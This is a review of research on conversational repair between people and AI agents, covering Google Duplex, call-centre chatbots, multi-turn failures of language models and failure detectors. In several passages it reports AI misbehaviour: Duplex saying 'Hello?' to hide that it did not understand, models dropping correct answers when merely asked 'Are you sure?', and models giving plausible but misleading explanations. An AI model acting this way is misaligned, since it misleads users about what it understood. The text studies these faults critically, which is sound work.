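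The reported exchange contains no repair of the usual sort, such as "Sorry?", because each speaker understood the other's words. A system that looked for requests for repair would have found little, and one that looked for swearing might have drawn the wrong conclusion. Another Dallas supervisor told reporters that she took profanity as a sign that something was really wrong, whereas the captain threatened to end the call over it. The transfer to the captain is also a warning, because he had more authority but sent Boff back to the questions Boff was objecting to.

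The Dallas call is an extreme case and doesn't show how often this happens, but it is not unique. *On being heard in emergency calls* (Svennevig, 2012) traces how hostility grew over a series of emergency calls with a fatal outcome. Riou and colleagues conclude from it that callers can turn hostile when call-takers withhold small acknowledgements. *Something really weird has happened* (2015) examines another call that ended in tragedy. In that call, questions about who the caller was, where she was, and what she had to do with the matter repeatedly drew attention away from the possible danger.

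BusinessGhana describes a standard practice that would have helped Boff. Call-takers tell the caller an ambulance is on its way as soon as they have sent one, then continue with their questions. Because the caller knows the ambulance is coming, the remaining questions can no longer sound like reasons not to send one.

### Google Duplex and the Conversational Action Test

Google Duplex was an AI system that phoned restaurants and hair salons to make bookings for users. Google demonstrated it in 2018 and has since withdrawn it. Albert and colleagues transcribed every recording they could find, five complete calls and several fragments. Most came from Google's own publicity and technical material and seem to have been edited. Reporters had found that call-centre staff placed up to a quarter of the calls in Google's booking service, so the researchers had to assume that the caller in the recordings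 was the machine.

The comparison material was one booking call by a human Google worker, a corpus of about 500 calls between people (including calls to surgeries, vets and a university), and the field's classic recordings.

The Conversational Action Test checks whether a system can do one job within one kind of call, such as getting from the greeting to the reason for the call. An analyst chooses the job, works out from recordings of people what it takes to do it, and turns this into a criterion that anyone can check in a transcript. The analyst then compares the system's calls with that criterion. In the Turing test, by contrast, a judge questions a hidden partner and decides whether it is human. A pass on the Conversational Action Test applies only to that job in that kind of call and doesn't show that the system is intelligent or human. Setting a pass mark at all is unusual in a field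 that normally describes talk without grading it.

Duplex handled the basic opening well. It returned the greeting and asked for a table or haircut at the expected point. It also said "um" just before the request, as human callers often do. In one call, Duplex greets the restaurant, announces that it is Google's automated booking service and will record the call, and only then says "um" and asks for a table. Google's engineers had said that such hesitations covered processing delays, but Albert and colleagues think the system may have learned where to place the "um" from recorded calls. Other hesitations in the recordings seemed out of place.

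In three of the Duplex calls, a restaurant answers with its name and an offer of help, and Duplex responds with a second summons, "Hello?" The person says "Hello" again, and Duplex says "Hi" and makes its request. This worked each time. But in the calls between people, a second summons followed trouble that both parties could hear, such as silence or overlapping talk, whereas in the Duplex calls the person had already said everything an opening needs.

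Albert and colleagues describe this "Hello?" as a device for getting past a point where the system's incompetence might otherwise show. They compare it to Lenny, a set of 16 recorded lines in an old man's voice that keeps telemarketers talking. Lenny understands nothing, but when it plays "Hello? Are you there?" the telemarketers often start again. A reset like this moves the call along without either side finding out what went wrong. A restaurant loses a second or two this way, but a caller who had just spent a minute explaining a billing problem would lose much more if the agent answered with "Hello?"

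The recordings also include three requests for repair from the people Duplex rang. All three calls moved on afterwards, which satisfies the basic criterion, but Albert and colleagues found the answers imprecise:

- Duplex asked for a table on May twenty-fifth. The restaurant said, "Sorry, what day?" Duplex gave the day of the week and the whole date again.
- Duplex was dictating a telephone number when the other person asked it to start over. It began a new sentence, "The number is", instead of just giving the digits.
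- Duplex asked for a table on "Wednesday the seventh", and the restaurant replied, "For seven people?" Duplex said that it was for four people.

The first two criticisms seem harsh. A person might well answer "what day?" with "Friday, May twenty-fifth", since the speaker could have missed either part. The third case matters more. The restaurant had evidently heard the date as the size of the party. Duplex corrected the number but didn't catch the mishearing that had prompted the question, so the restaurant had to ask when the booking was for and then guess: "Today? Tonight?" An answer such as "No, the seventh, and there are four of us" would have cleared up both the date and the party size.

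The study is useful for showing that a call can meet every criterion for success even when trouble in it goes unexamined. It can't show how often Duplex failed, because a company chose the five calls for publicity and failed calls were the least likely to be included.

### What callers make of a chatbot that answers

Korbut (2023), in *How Conversational are "Conversational Agents"?*, studied a voice chatbot that answered calls to the municipal call centre of a large Russian city. At the end of 2019, the centre took about three million calls a month, and the chatbot handled around half a million of them. It picked keywords out of what callers said, matched them to one of 62 questions, and read out official information. If the question was outside its range or communication broke down, it forwarded the call to a human operator.

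Korbut analysed all 100 calls that came in over several minutes one day in May 2019. The bot opened by saying hello, calling itself a "virtual operator" of the call centre, and asking, "What is your question?" Its voice was flat, partly on purpose, because Russian law forbids deceiving customers about whether they are talking to a machine. Callers seldom returned the greeting, but this is weak evidence that they treated the bot differently, because Whalen and Zimmerman had found the same in calls to human emergency operators. The form of their requests is better evidence, because callers adapted their speech to what they thought, after one turn, the bot could hear. Many said a single word, as if typing into a search engine, and some also adjusted their speed, volume and intonation until they sounded rather like the bot.

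In 26 of the 100 calls, the caller was silent after the bot's question. After four seconds the bot said, "Please, don't be silent," and if the caller still said nothing, "Speak." An earlier version had played an announcement and a beep. The call centre removed both to make the opening more natural, but the silences persisted.

Korbut finds several explanations in what callers did next. One woman said "hello?" and then a longer "hello", so she evidently thought it was the bot's turn or that the line had gone dead. Another breathed in, started, broke off and started again, because she had trouble putting her question into words. A man muttered about the machine to someone in the room. He wanted a human operator and saw no way to reach one. The bot could have forwarded his call but hadn't said so in its opening.

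The bot also misled callers by always waiting four seconds before taking its turn. One woman asked for a telephone number, heard nothing, made the request more specific, and heard nothing again. She was on a third, simpler version when the bot talked over her. She had taken each pause as a sign that her wording had failed. This was reasonable, since a silence of just over a second prompted another "hello" in one of the university calls from Albert and colleagues.

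Korbut does not count the different reasons for silence, and keyword systems with a fixed four-second delay are old technology. A faster agent would avoid some of these collisions, but it would still have to tell callers in its first turn what it can do, because callers had no other way of knowing.

### Callers who lead up to a request

Many callers begin with a pre-sequence before stating their business. A pre-sequence is talk that prepares for an action, such as a request, without yet performing it. For example, "My car is stalled" may come before a request for a lift, and the listener can respond to that request before it is made. Call-takers also use pre-sequences, as when they ask whether a customer has an email address before asking for it.

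In a recorded call to a holiday company, a woman begins by explaining why she is phoning instead of using the website. She says she is "a lady of a certain age" and doesn't know what she has pressed. The salesperson laughs along with her and leaves her room to continue. The woman then says she is trying to make a booking.

Conversation analysts tried this kind of opening on two versions of a bank's chatbot. The earlier version suggested starting another chat elsewhere on the bank's website, or telephoning, which is poor advice for someone who has just said she can't manage websites. The later version prompted her to try again. Neither detected that a request was coming, and both left her to get the conversation started.

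A large language model from OpenAI did recognize it. It also wished the woman good evening, reassured her several times, agreed that websites are frustrating, invited her to put the computer away and rest her eyes, and promised to take care of the technical side before asking where and when she wanted to go. The salesperson's laugh had worked better because it let the customer say what she wanted in her own words. The model's questions happened to suit a customer who wanted to book, but they would not have helped one who wanted to cancel.

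One example from each system can't show how often either failure occurs, but the two examples suggest that the problem has changed. The bank's chatbot missed the lead-up altogether, whereas the newer model understood it and then took over.

### What an agent should settle in its first turns

What follows is design inference. Most of the calls above are between people, and only the South African trial compared one opening with another.

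An agent should give the institution's name in the words that callers use for it, and say that it is an automated system. The law may require this disclosure anyway. Disclosure has a drawback, since some businesses reportedly ignored Duplex's calls as spam after it began to announce itself. But people adjust how they talk to what they think is listening, and they can only do that well if they know what it is. For the same reason, the agent should mention early that it can pass the call to a person, if it can, so that a caller like Korbut's, who stayed silent, knows to ask for one.

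The agent should then let the caller give the reason for the call. If it needs another fact first, such as an account number, it should expect many callers to explain their problem anyway, and acknowledge and keep what they say. Saying "You can't get into your account. What's the number on your card?" takes little longer than asking the question alone. When the agent returns to the problem, it should repeat what the caller said and ask them to confirm it, rather than ask for the story again. Software can store every word, so losing the information is a smaller risk than leaving the caller with no evidence that it was kept.

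When a caller is leading up to something, "Go ahead" or "Of course" is probably enough. The agent shouldn't decide what the call is about from the first few words. The woman who couldn't wake her husband, for example, began by doubting that it was an emergency.

If the caller says "hello?" partway through the call, the agent has probably been silent for too long. It should say that it is still there and carry on from where it left off. When the agent doesn't understand a turn, it should be wary of saying "Hello?" to cover this, and should say which part it missed.

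The agent also needs to make clear what its questions are for. If it has already accepted the request, it should say so before asking anything else: "I'm booking the engineer now, and I need to know which floor you're on." If the answers will decide whether the caller qualifies, it should say that, since callers are likely to suspect it. When a caller objects to a question, repeating it in the same words is the worst choice. The agent can explain why it needs the answer, do without it, or hand the call to someone who can act on the request and won't begin with the same question.

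## Do people and AI systems repair trouble with each other as people do?

*Plans and Situated Actions* (Suchman, 1987) gave an early answer, based on films of newcomers using a large Xerox copier with a computerized help system. They worked in pairs so that they would talk to each other about what they were doing. The system prompted them for the job they wanted, chose a plan for it and displayed the instructions one step at a time.

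The system could detect only events that changed the state of the copier, such as someone pressing a button or opening a door. It couldn't hear the users tell each other that they were lost, or see them looking at the wrong part. In the transcripts, Suchman put what the machine could detect in one column and what it couldn't in another. Much of what a human helper would have noticed was in the second column.

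Two kinds of breakdown followed. In a false alarm, users thought they had made a mistake when they hadn't. For instance, some jobs needed the same step for every page, so the display returned to an instruction the users had just followed. When a person repeats an instruction, it often means the first attempt failed, and users could take the display the same way. In the other kind, which Suchman called a garden path, users misunderstood an instruction and did the wrong thing, but the sensors registered it as a legitimate step. The machine moved on, the users took this as confirmation, and the misunderstanding went unnoticed.

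A chat agent today receives every word its user sends, which is far more information than the copier had. But it has no access to what the user types and then deletes, or says to a colleague.

### People ask machines for less

People may also hold back from repair because they know they are dealing with a machine. *Co-constructing intersubjectivity with artificial conversational agents* (Corti and Gillespie, 2016) tested this with Cleverbot, a chatbot that often gave unrelated replies. Corti's doctoral thesis, *Developing the cyranoid method of mediated interpersonal communication* (2015), contains a version of the study with the details.

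Each of 108 adults spoke aloud to Cleverbot for ten minutes. Half of them read its replies on a screen. The other half sat opposite a woman who wore a hidden earpiece and spoke Cleverbot's words as if they were her own. Within each half, the researchers told some people that a chatbot was choosing the words and told the others nothing.

Corti then counted the requests for repair that people made after each of Cleverbot's 3,612 turns, leaving out those that came from mishearing. The odds of a request were 32% lower with the screen than with the woman, and 41% lower when people knew about the chatbot. Both estimates are imprecise, with plausible ranges of 3% to 52% lower for the first and 14% to 59% lower for the second.

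People often let nonsensical replies pass. When one participant asked about a strike on the London Underground, the screen showed a reply about "a celestial being" with powers of divine intervention, and the participant said, "Fair enough."

When Cleverbot asked people for repair, they made a proper attempt about 84% of the time. Corti found no difference between the conditions, but with only 210 such requests the experiment could have missed a fairly large one. Corti suggests that answering a request for repair is close to a reflex, whereas making one assumes that the other party can go back over what it said. That assumption was usually wrong for Cleverbot, which repaired its own trouble in only about 22% of cases when people asked, so it was reasonable for some people to stop asking.

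Abbaschian applies the finding to AI agents that write messages on people's behalf, which are very different from a chatbot that talked nonsense to volunteers a decade ago. Current systems give people much less to query, and people have had years to get used to them. The direction of the effect is plausible, but a designer shouldn't rely on its size. The safer inference is that a user's silence is even weaker evidence of understanding when the user is talking to a machine than to a person.

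### Users do most of the correcting

*Performance without understanding* (Pütz and Esposito, 2024) argues that chatbots get through trouble because their users do the repair work. Pütz and Esposito tried out repairs on ChatGPT when it ran on GPT-3.5, an early large language model (a system trained on enormous amounts of text to generate text).

In one test the user writes, "I dropped a violin on the bottle and it broke." Either object could have broken. ChatGPT doesn't ask which and offers sympathy about the violin. Pütz and Esposito then edited the user's next message to see how the reply changed:

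- The user mentions small pieces of glass without correcting anything. ChatGPT switches to the bottle and gives safety advice, with no sign that it had said something different before.
- The user says that the bottle broke, not the violin. ChatGPT apologizes and gets the whole event right.
- The user says that "the other thing" broke and mentions the glass. ChatGPT apologizes again, but now describes somebody dropping a bottle.

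The last reply uses the new information but loses part of the original story. A person would reinterpret the first turn, as the chief engineer did with Annie's question about the roads. Pütz and Esposito conclude that ChatGPT did not do this, and that its good replies were only accidentally correct.

In their other striking example, ChatGPT says that 9791, a prime number, is not prime. Asked "Are you sure?", it apologizes and says the number is prime. Asked whether it is sure now, it goes back to the wrong answer.

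These are a handful of invented dialogues with a model that is now very old. "Accidentally correct" is also a strong conclusion to draw from one muddled retelling, which a tired person might have produced too. But larger studies support the observation that users do most of the repair.

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) compares three sets of English conversations. Two come from real chatbot use. WildChat contains chats from people who let researchers keep them in return for free access to OpenAI's models, and the other set consists of logs from Microsoft's Bing Chat. In the third, MultiWOZ, a person played the assistant. The researchers had a language model label what each turn did, and checked a sample by hand.

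Corrections and rewordings together made up about 23% of users' turns with the chatbots, compared with about 7% when a person played the assistant. Some users also gave up on a conversation and started again. Among WildChat users with more than one conversation, about 11% of sessions began with a corrected or reworded version of something the user had asked in the previous half hour. A company that examined each session separately would miss these restarts.

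Corti found less repair with a machine, and Shaikh and colleagues found more, but they counted different things. Corti's participants could have asked Cleverbot what it meant, but often didn't. The chatbot users in Shaikh and colleagues' study wanted something done, and said so when the chatbot did the wrong thing. People seem to correct a machine quite readily when it misunderstands their request, but leave much of what it says unquestioned. If so, customers are more likely to tell an agent about a wrong booking than about an explanation they couldn't follow.

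Users who had just signalled trouble were also more likely to signal it in their next turn. In WildChat, 12% of users' first follow-ups signalled trouble, compared with 30% of turns that came right after a trouble signal. In Bing Chat, the figures were 8% and 32%. Shaikh and colleagues describe this as failures compounding, though difficult requests would produce the same pattern even if the first failure didn't cause the later ones.

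### When the exchange gets stuck

Some users stop trying to repair the trouble. *A Conversation Analysis of Non-Progress and Coping Strategies* (Li, Yeh and colleagues, 2020) examines three months of conversations between 1,685 customers and a bank's chatbot. It identifies 12 types of "non-progress", its term for exchanges that were getting nowhere.

A preliminary paper from 2019, *When There is No Progress with a Task-Oriented Chatbot*, covers 1,837 users of a bank's chatbot and 19,449 messages. Users got stuck more often when they asked for information than when they gave it. They most often responded by dropping the topic, followed in order by rephrasing, adding words, repeating themselves and removing words. Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Tell Me When Users Leave*, found that the type of error and recent requests for information helped predict when users would abandon such a service.

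Rephrasing and adding detail are ordinary repair. Dropping the topic is more worrying, because the log doesn't show what happened next. Some customers may have phoned the bank, and others may have gone without an answer. If the bank judged its chatbot by the containment rate, the share of contacts that end without reaching a human, it would count the second group as successes.

Repetition can also be misleading. In *Working with Troubles and Failures in Conversation between Humans and Robots*, Förster, Romeo and colleagues report a talk by Saul Albert about a disabled man who controlled his lights and other devices through an Amazon Echo. When a command failed, he sometimes repeated it within earshot of his carer, who then helped without being asked. At other times the carer stood back and let him sort it out, even when doing the job by hand would have been quicker. In a log, the repeated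 commands would look like a user stuck in a loop. An agent that called for help after every third failed command would take over the decision about when the carer should step in, which the two of them were already handling well.

### Talking around a voice agent

With a voice agent, people also have to avoid setting it off by accident. In *Everything Counts*, Rudaz, Broth and Mlynář (2025) analysed videos from 2022 of museum visitors with Pepper, a humanoid robot, and videos from 2025 of people using ChatGPT's voice mode at home while they played cards or read the newspaper. Pepper followed scripts and ChatGPT generated its replies with a language model, but both appear to have taken turns in the same simple way, by detecting speech, waiting for a certain length of silence, and then replying.

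Some voice systems can't tell a question from a remark to somebody else in the room, and may treat "uh huh" as a complete turn and respond to it. Rudaz and colleagues found that people using such a system shaped their talk around the constant risk of setting off another response. They ask whether better microphones and speech recognition have made the problem worse, since a system that picks up more speech has more to respond to.

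Between people, a listener who says "uh huh" shows that they are following and that the speaker can continue. If people learn to keep quiet so as not to interrupt the agent, they remove one of the ordinary signs of understanding. A later silence then becomes harder to interpret, which could affect repair. This is an inference, since Rudaz and colleagues did not measure whether keeping quiet affects misunderstandings. Systems that predict the end of a turn from wording and intonation exist, but Rudaz and colleagues found almost none in commercial products.

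### How often models ask

Shaikh and colleagues also found that the chatbots asked for clarification in 2% of their turns, a third as often as their users did. The people who played the assistant in MultiWOZ also asked for clarification in only 2% of their turns, so on this measure the models behaved like human assistants. Shaikh and colleagues instead present the result as a gap between models and people. The datasets contain different tasks, so both comparisons are rough.

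The clearer difference is in how much the assistants said. The models gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for the people playing assistants. A long answer that covers several possible meanings can spare the user a question, but the user then has to find the relevant part and notice if it's missing. Models also seldom asked questions that built on what the user had said. Users asked about 16 times as many of these as the models did, whereas in MultiWOZ they asked less than twice as many as the person playing the assistant.

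The team built RIFTS, a set of 1,740 opening requests from WildChat, to test whether models ask questions at the right moments. Some requests need no question, such as which of two English phrases is better. Others are plainly incomplete, such as code with no instruction. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did the appropriate thing about 23% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice. They were right on 96% of the requests that needed no question and only about 2% of the rest, which means they almost never asked one.

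The team also trained a small model to predict, from a request alone, how the user would react to the reply. When it predicted trouble, they added an instruction for the assistant to ask a question. This raised the figure for one small Llama model to 54%.

The low scores partly reflect how the test was built. The team counted a request as needing a question if their model predicted that the user would later run into trouble, and the model was only somewhat better than chance. One such request was "What causes tailbone pain?", which many people would be happy to have answered directly. But when a user sends only a block of code, not asking what they want is hard to defend.

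Asking more questions doesn't always help. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude* (Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß, 2026) cites research from other settings which found that models asked more clarification questions than people did, and asked more as a conversation went on, whereas people usually give up on a repair after a turn or two. Many of the models' questions were too general to be useful.

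### Details that arrive late

If a model doesn't ask, it has to guess, and later turns may prove the guess wrong. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested how well models recover. They took 600 instructions for tasks such as writing code, querying a database and solving arithmetic problems, and split each into pieces. A language model playing the user then revealed at most one piece per turn.

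One problem begins, "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" Later turns add that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, wants 60, and loses 2 every 15 minutes to melting. A model that answers before it learns about the melting will get three hours. Jay actually gains only 12 snowballs an hour, so the right answer is five hours.

Laban and Hayashi ran 15 models on six kinds of task, ten times for each instruction, for more than 200,000 conversations in total. On average, performance was 39% lower than when the model received the whole instruction at once. Strong models lost about as much as weak ones, and the two models that reasoned at length before answering did no better. When the researchers put all the pieces into one message as a bulleted list, performance was 95% of the original, so splitting up and rewording the instructions explains very little of the drop.

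Most of the loss came from inconsistency. The researchers measured each model's aptitude by its score in the best tenth of its runs, and its unreliability by the gap between the best tenth and the worst tenth. When the details arrived over several turns, aptitude fell by 16%, while unreliability more than doubled. Given the same instruction, a model could succeed in one conversation and fail in the next, and its scores differed by about 50 points out of 100 between its best and worst runs.

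The transcripts suggest this happened because models offered complete solutions too early, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then built on their own earlier answers when new details should have changed them. They also gave too much weight to the first and last turns and too little to the middle ones. In terms of repair, the user's new details could have exposed the models' misunderstandings, but the models often failed to detect them.

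Reminders helped only partly. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93 with the full instruction and 59 when the details came one at a time. Repeating all the earlier details at every turn raised the score to 65, and restating everything once at the end raised it to 77. GPT-4o scored 91 when given the same information in a fresh conversation. The gap between 77 and 91 presumably comes from the failed attempts still in the conversation. When an agent has gone wrong, starting again from a clean statement of the request is probably better than adding another correction to the thread.

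The simulated user never complained or said "No, I meant", so the experiment tests whether a model adjusts to new details, not how it handles an explicit correction. No people attempted the tasks, either. Someone who heard the snowball problem in pieces might also blurt out "three hours", though they would probably change their answer when they heard about the melting.

### Has the gap narrowed in 2026?

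In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attribute the drop to a mismatch between what the user wants and what the model takes the user to want, rather than to a lack of ability. They report a method that reduces the drop considerably in a range of models.

Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, trained models to close the gap by learning from copies of themselves. One copy, the teacher, saw the whole task at once. Another got the same information over several turns and learned to match the teacher's answers. After this training, small models from four families reached 92% to 100% of their single-turn performance. The method doesn't need a stronger model as the teacher, which matters because even the most advanced models still had the gap in May 2026, according to Chen and colleagues.

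So the drop that Laban and Hayashi measured is not a permanent feature of language models. None of these papers can show whether the companies behind the leading models have fixed it in models released later in 2026.

Lachenmaier and colleagues studied repair more directly. They gave five models 5,111 arithmetic problems, about half of which had no answer, and questioned each reply in three ways that roughly match the three forms human listeners use. They asked an open question ("Are you sure?"), pointed to the answer ("Are you sure that 12 is correct?"), and offered an alternative that was always wrong ("Shouldn't it be 36?").

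| Model | Right on answerable problems | Recognized unanswerable problems | Right answers to answerable problems kept when questioned | Wrong answers to unanswerable problems kept when questioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97% | 41% | 99% | 73–77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 42% | 98% | 43–48% |
| Phi-4 | 97% | 45% | 97–100% | 77–92% |
| Mistral 7B | 85% | 40% | 63–92% | About 40% after the first two questions |
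| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled version) | 95% | 18% | 57–69% | 44–51% |

GPT-4o and Phi-4 seldom gave up a right answer, but they kept wrong ones nearly as often. The DeepSeek model dropped about half of its wrong answers and also a third or more of its right ones. Claude did better than all three, except when the user proposed 36. In that case it corrected only 13% of its wrong answers to unanswerable problems and replaced 39% with a new wrong answer. Changing an answer as ChatGPT did about 9791 is therefore common in some models and rare in others.

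Between people, a question like "He is?" usually makes the speaker check what they said. With these models, whether such a question changes the answer depends heavily on the model, so a customer can't conclude much from whether an agent stands by its answer or withdraws it. If a customer disputes a bill, for instance, the agent should look up the account again rather than answer again without checking.

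When a question was unanswerable, the models often mentioned the problem and answered anyway. Claude did this in about 70% of its wrong answers, according to an automatic count that was right only three times in four. A person who noticed that a number was missing would normally ask for it.

The test is harsher than most real conversations. The models had instructions to put a final answer in a box, which may have encouraged them to produce a number. "Are you sure?" also gives them no new information, so it is much less helpful than a correction like "No, I meant the twentieth." The results are a warning about how much models can differ, but they don't measure the best models available now, because the newest of the five dates from 2025.

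### Can findings about people become rules for machines?

Graham Button raised an older objection to using human conversation as a guide at all. In *Going Up a Blind Alley* (1990), he argued that the rules of conversation are not the kind of thing a programmer can install. When conversation analysts say that a question calls for an answer, they are describing something people use to make sense of each other. If no answer comes, the asker may wonder whether the other person is deaf, offended or thinking. People can follow the rule, break it deliberately, or complain when somebody else breaks it, whereas a rule in a program simply produces an output. For Button, a machine that runs on such rules isn't doing what speakers do, even if it resembles a speaker.

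Rudaz and colleagues describe a practical version of this difficulty. An engineer who knows how people jointly organize their turns still doesn't know what has to happen inside each participant to produce that organization.

Timing is a good example. When OpenAI launched GPT-4o in 2024, it cited a study of ten languages which had found that people typically reply after about a quarter of a second. One of the researchers responded that OpenAI had mistaken the average for a target, when delays and overlaps carry meaning. For example, a pause after an invitation often means the answer will be no. An agent that always replies in a quarter of a second matches the average but loses the meaning carried by variations in timing.

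Some conversation analysts also object to the grading. They compare their work to the study of pebbles, which differ from one another but are not good or bad. Early assumptions and long-winded answers, the faults that Laban and Hayashi found in language models, also occur in recorded sales calls between people. Those calls may be unpleasant or inefficient, but they are still conversations.

This is a good argument against scoring an agent on how "conversational" it is, but a much weaker one against checking whether callers got what they rang for. In the study of GP surgeries, for example, the standard was what the patients themselves treated as a problem.

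The most practical reply to Button comes from conversation design, the planning of what chatbots and voice agents say. In *Conversational UX Design* (2019), Robert Moore and Raphael Arar turned sequences that conversation analysts had described into patterns for chatbots, in a system developed at IBM called the Natural Conversation Framework. *Understanding is a Two-Way Street* (Moore and colleagues, 2024) concentrates on repair by users. Moore and colleagues observe that chatbots often ask people to rephrase, but designers seldom make it as easy for people to ask the same of the chatbot. Their patterns let a user ask an agent to repeat or rephrase what it said.

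This doesn't refute Button, but a designer doesn't need to settle whether the agent follows a rule in the way people do. The designer can claim only that someone who says "What do you mean?" will get an explanation instead of the same sentence again, and can test that with users. However, fixed patterns cover only the repairs somebody thought of in advance. Duplex, for instance, missed the mishearing behind "For seven people?"

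Patrick Healey, whose talk Förster and colleagues summarize, argues that no two people understand a word in exactly the same way, so human conversation already works by catching and fixing misunderstandings as they occur. Machines could in principle do the same, he argues, and designers could give up what the report calls "the fantasy of perfect competence". Their systems would need to recognize signs of misunderstanding and revise their interpretation on the spot. The results from Laban and Hayashi suggest that revising the interpretation is at least as hard as recognizing the signs. Korbut goes further than Healey, arguing from how callers put their inquiries to the Russian municipal chatbot that such agents are already conversational in the proper sense.

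Large language models complicate the argument because nobody writes the rules of conversation into them. They pick up regularities from text people have written, which is how one could recognize the holiday caller's lead-up to a request. Pütz and Esposito still think that users should adapt, by learning to communicate in ways that suit the machines and staying critical of the answers. That may be reasonable advice for somebody who uses a chatbot every day at work, but much less so for a patient who rings a surgery twice a year. An agent that answers such calls will have to do more of the repair itself or pass the call to someone who can.

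## Can a system tell from the conversation that it is failing?

A system can recognize some failures from the conversation, mainly those the user has made visible. How well it does this depends on what its designers count as failure. Braggaar, Liebrecht and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, reviewed 122 studies and found that researchers measured many different qualities and often didn't make clear how. Scores from different detectors are therefore seldom comparable.

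A detector can have any of three targets, and a call to the dental surgery could involve all of them:

- **A repair initiation.** The caller says "Sorry, which day?", and the detector has to recognize that the caller is signalling a problem.
- **A breakdown that nobody has signalled.** The agent answers a request for an appointment with the surgery's address. The caller hasn't reacted yet, but the detector has to judge that the conversation has gone wrong.
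- **A bad ending.** Nothing is plainly wrong after two exchanges, but many calls that began this way ended with the caller hanging up.

### Recognizing a request for repair

Ngo, Rollet and colleagues (2025), in *Mm, Wat?*, trained a detector on Dutch recordings of 19 pairs of people. One person in each pair described an odd geometric object, and the other had to find it on a screen. The recordings contained 10 open requests for repair, 31 requests for a specific item and 252 understanding checks.

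The detector used pretrained models to turn the words and the sound into numbers. The researchers also added features that conversation analysts had linked to repair. These included question forms, repetition and references to earlier talk in the words, and pauses, pitch and loudness in the sound.

The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of alarms that are right) and recall (the share of real cases found). A perfect score is 100.

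| Information used | F1 |
|---|---|
| Words, from a pretrained model | 78.9 |
| Sound, from a pretrained model | 70.6 |
| Both pretrained models | 82.1 |
| Hand-chosen features of the words | 80.4 |
| Hand-chosen features of the sound | 77.3 |
| Both sets of hand-chosen features | 81.8 |
| Everything | 94.6 |

Pauses were among the most useful features. The full detector still missed a few short or flatly spoken cases, including one that translates as "sorry again?"

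A live agent is unlikely to reach a score of 94.6, because the full detector used the two stretches of talk after each candidate as well as the two before it. The later talk often included the other person's solution, a strong clue that somebody had just asked for one. With only the earlier talk, the score was 82 to 84. The researchers had also added enough ordinary talk to make repairs about half of the examples, but repairs are much rarer in real conversation.

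The same team's follow-up, *Do Visual Features Improve Other-Initiated Repair Detection?* (Ngo, Rollet and colleagues, 2026), corrected the second problem. The team kept the natural proportions and put no conversation in both the training and the test data. The score from words and sound fell to 69.2. This is lower than it looks, because the measure averages the results for repairs and for ordinary talk, so a detector that never flagged a repair would score nearly 50.

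Adding video of both people raised the Dutch score to 79.6. In a set of French video calls, it raised the score from 67.0 to 71.1, but the detector flagged repairs less readily and recall dropped from 68% to 54%. The French set has only 47 repairs, so its figures are unstable. Frowns, steady gazes and head shakes helped in French, and leaning and tilting the head helped in Dutch. An agent on the telephone or in a text chat has none of these visual cues.

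The researchers also tested Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a small general-purpose model that takes text, sound and video, without training it for the task. It scored 54.1 in Dutch and 35.4 in French. Today's leading models are far stronger, so these scores are weak evidence of how well they would do.

*Human vs LLM in Conversational Repair Annotation* (Ngo, Rollet and colleagues, 2026) compared repair labels from people and language models. Where the two disagreed, Ngo and colleagues found that the models relied on patterns of words rather than conversational context, and gave reasonable-sounding but misleading explanations. This weakness may not depend on model size. A model that relies on word patterns could easily mislabel "Really?", whose meaning depends on context. A persuasive explanation is also poor evidence that a model has correctly detected a failure.

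### Breakdowns that nobody has signalled

From the mid-2010s, researchers competed in a series of dialogue breakdown detection challenges. *RSL19BD at DBDC4* (2019), a paper by one of the competing teams, defines a breakdown as a situation in which the user cannot proceed with the conversation. Given a chatbot's turn and the conversation before it, a detector had to label the turn "breakdown", "possible breakdown" or "not a breakdown", and estimate a probability for each label.

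*Offline and Online Satisfaction Prediction in Open-Domain Conversational Systems* (2020) describes the data from the third Dialogue Breakdown Detection Challenge, held in 2017. Thirty people labelled each turn, and the majority label was used. In the English test set, 39% of the chatbots' turns were breakdowns, and only 38% were clearly not breakdowns. The agents that companies use today presumably produce far fewer breakdowns for a detector to find.

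Conversation analysts would wait for the user's next turn before deciding something had gone wrong. The challenges asked onlookers to judge without it. Judging this early lets a system act before the user sees the bad reply. But onlookers may object to a reply the user would have let pass. They may also accept a fluent but wrong one, since they don't know what the user wanted.

*Improving Dialogue Breakdown Detection with Semi-Supervised Learning* (2020) reports that the winning entry in the fifth challenge, held in 2020, beat the next best by 0.135 in F1, on a scale from 0 to 1. The winning model had extra training on Reddit conversations. Language models have since made this kind of detector easier to build. On data from the same challenge, the detector in *ChatChecker* (2025) scored 0.764 in English and 0.832 in Japanese when possible breakdowns were counted as breakdowns. A rival system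 had reported a higher score in English (0.824) but a lower one in Japanese (0.754).

*Detect, Explain, Escalate* (2025) puts a monitor between the agent and the user. If the monitor flags a reply as risky, it escalates the reply to a stronger model, which corrects it before the user sees it. This may be a sensible step before involving a person. The study also used BETOLD, a collection of service dialogues, about a third of which broke down. To protect privacy, BETOLD replaces what people said with abstract labels for what they wanted, so a detector trained on it can't learn from differences in wording, such as "yes" versus "well, yes".

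### Predicting how a call will end

Around 2000, AT&T tried to predict which calls to its spoken dialogue system, How May I Help You, would fail, early enough to intervene. The system answered real customers while a member of staff listened and could take over. Walker, Langkilde-Geary and colleagues (2011) analysed 4,692 of these calls in *Automatically Training a Problematic Dialogue Predictor for a Spoken Dialogue System*. They classed about a third as problematic, meaning that the customer hung up, the staff member took over, or the system carried out a task the customer hadn't asked for.

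A program learned if-then rules from the system's logs, which included details such as how long the caller spoke and the system's confidence about the task. One rule flagged a call if the caller's second turn lasted more than about three seconds, the system had treated it as a request to dial a number, and the system had probably misunderstood.

After one exchange, the predictor was right about 69.6% of calls. Assuming that every call would succeed was right for 67.1%, so the first exchange added almost nothing. After two exchanges, accuracy rose to 79.2%. The predictor then caught half of the problematic calls, and four out of five calls it flagged were in fact problematic. With data from the whole call, accuracy reached 87%, but by then it was too late to help the caller.

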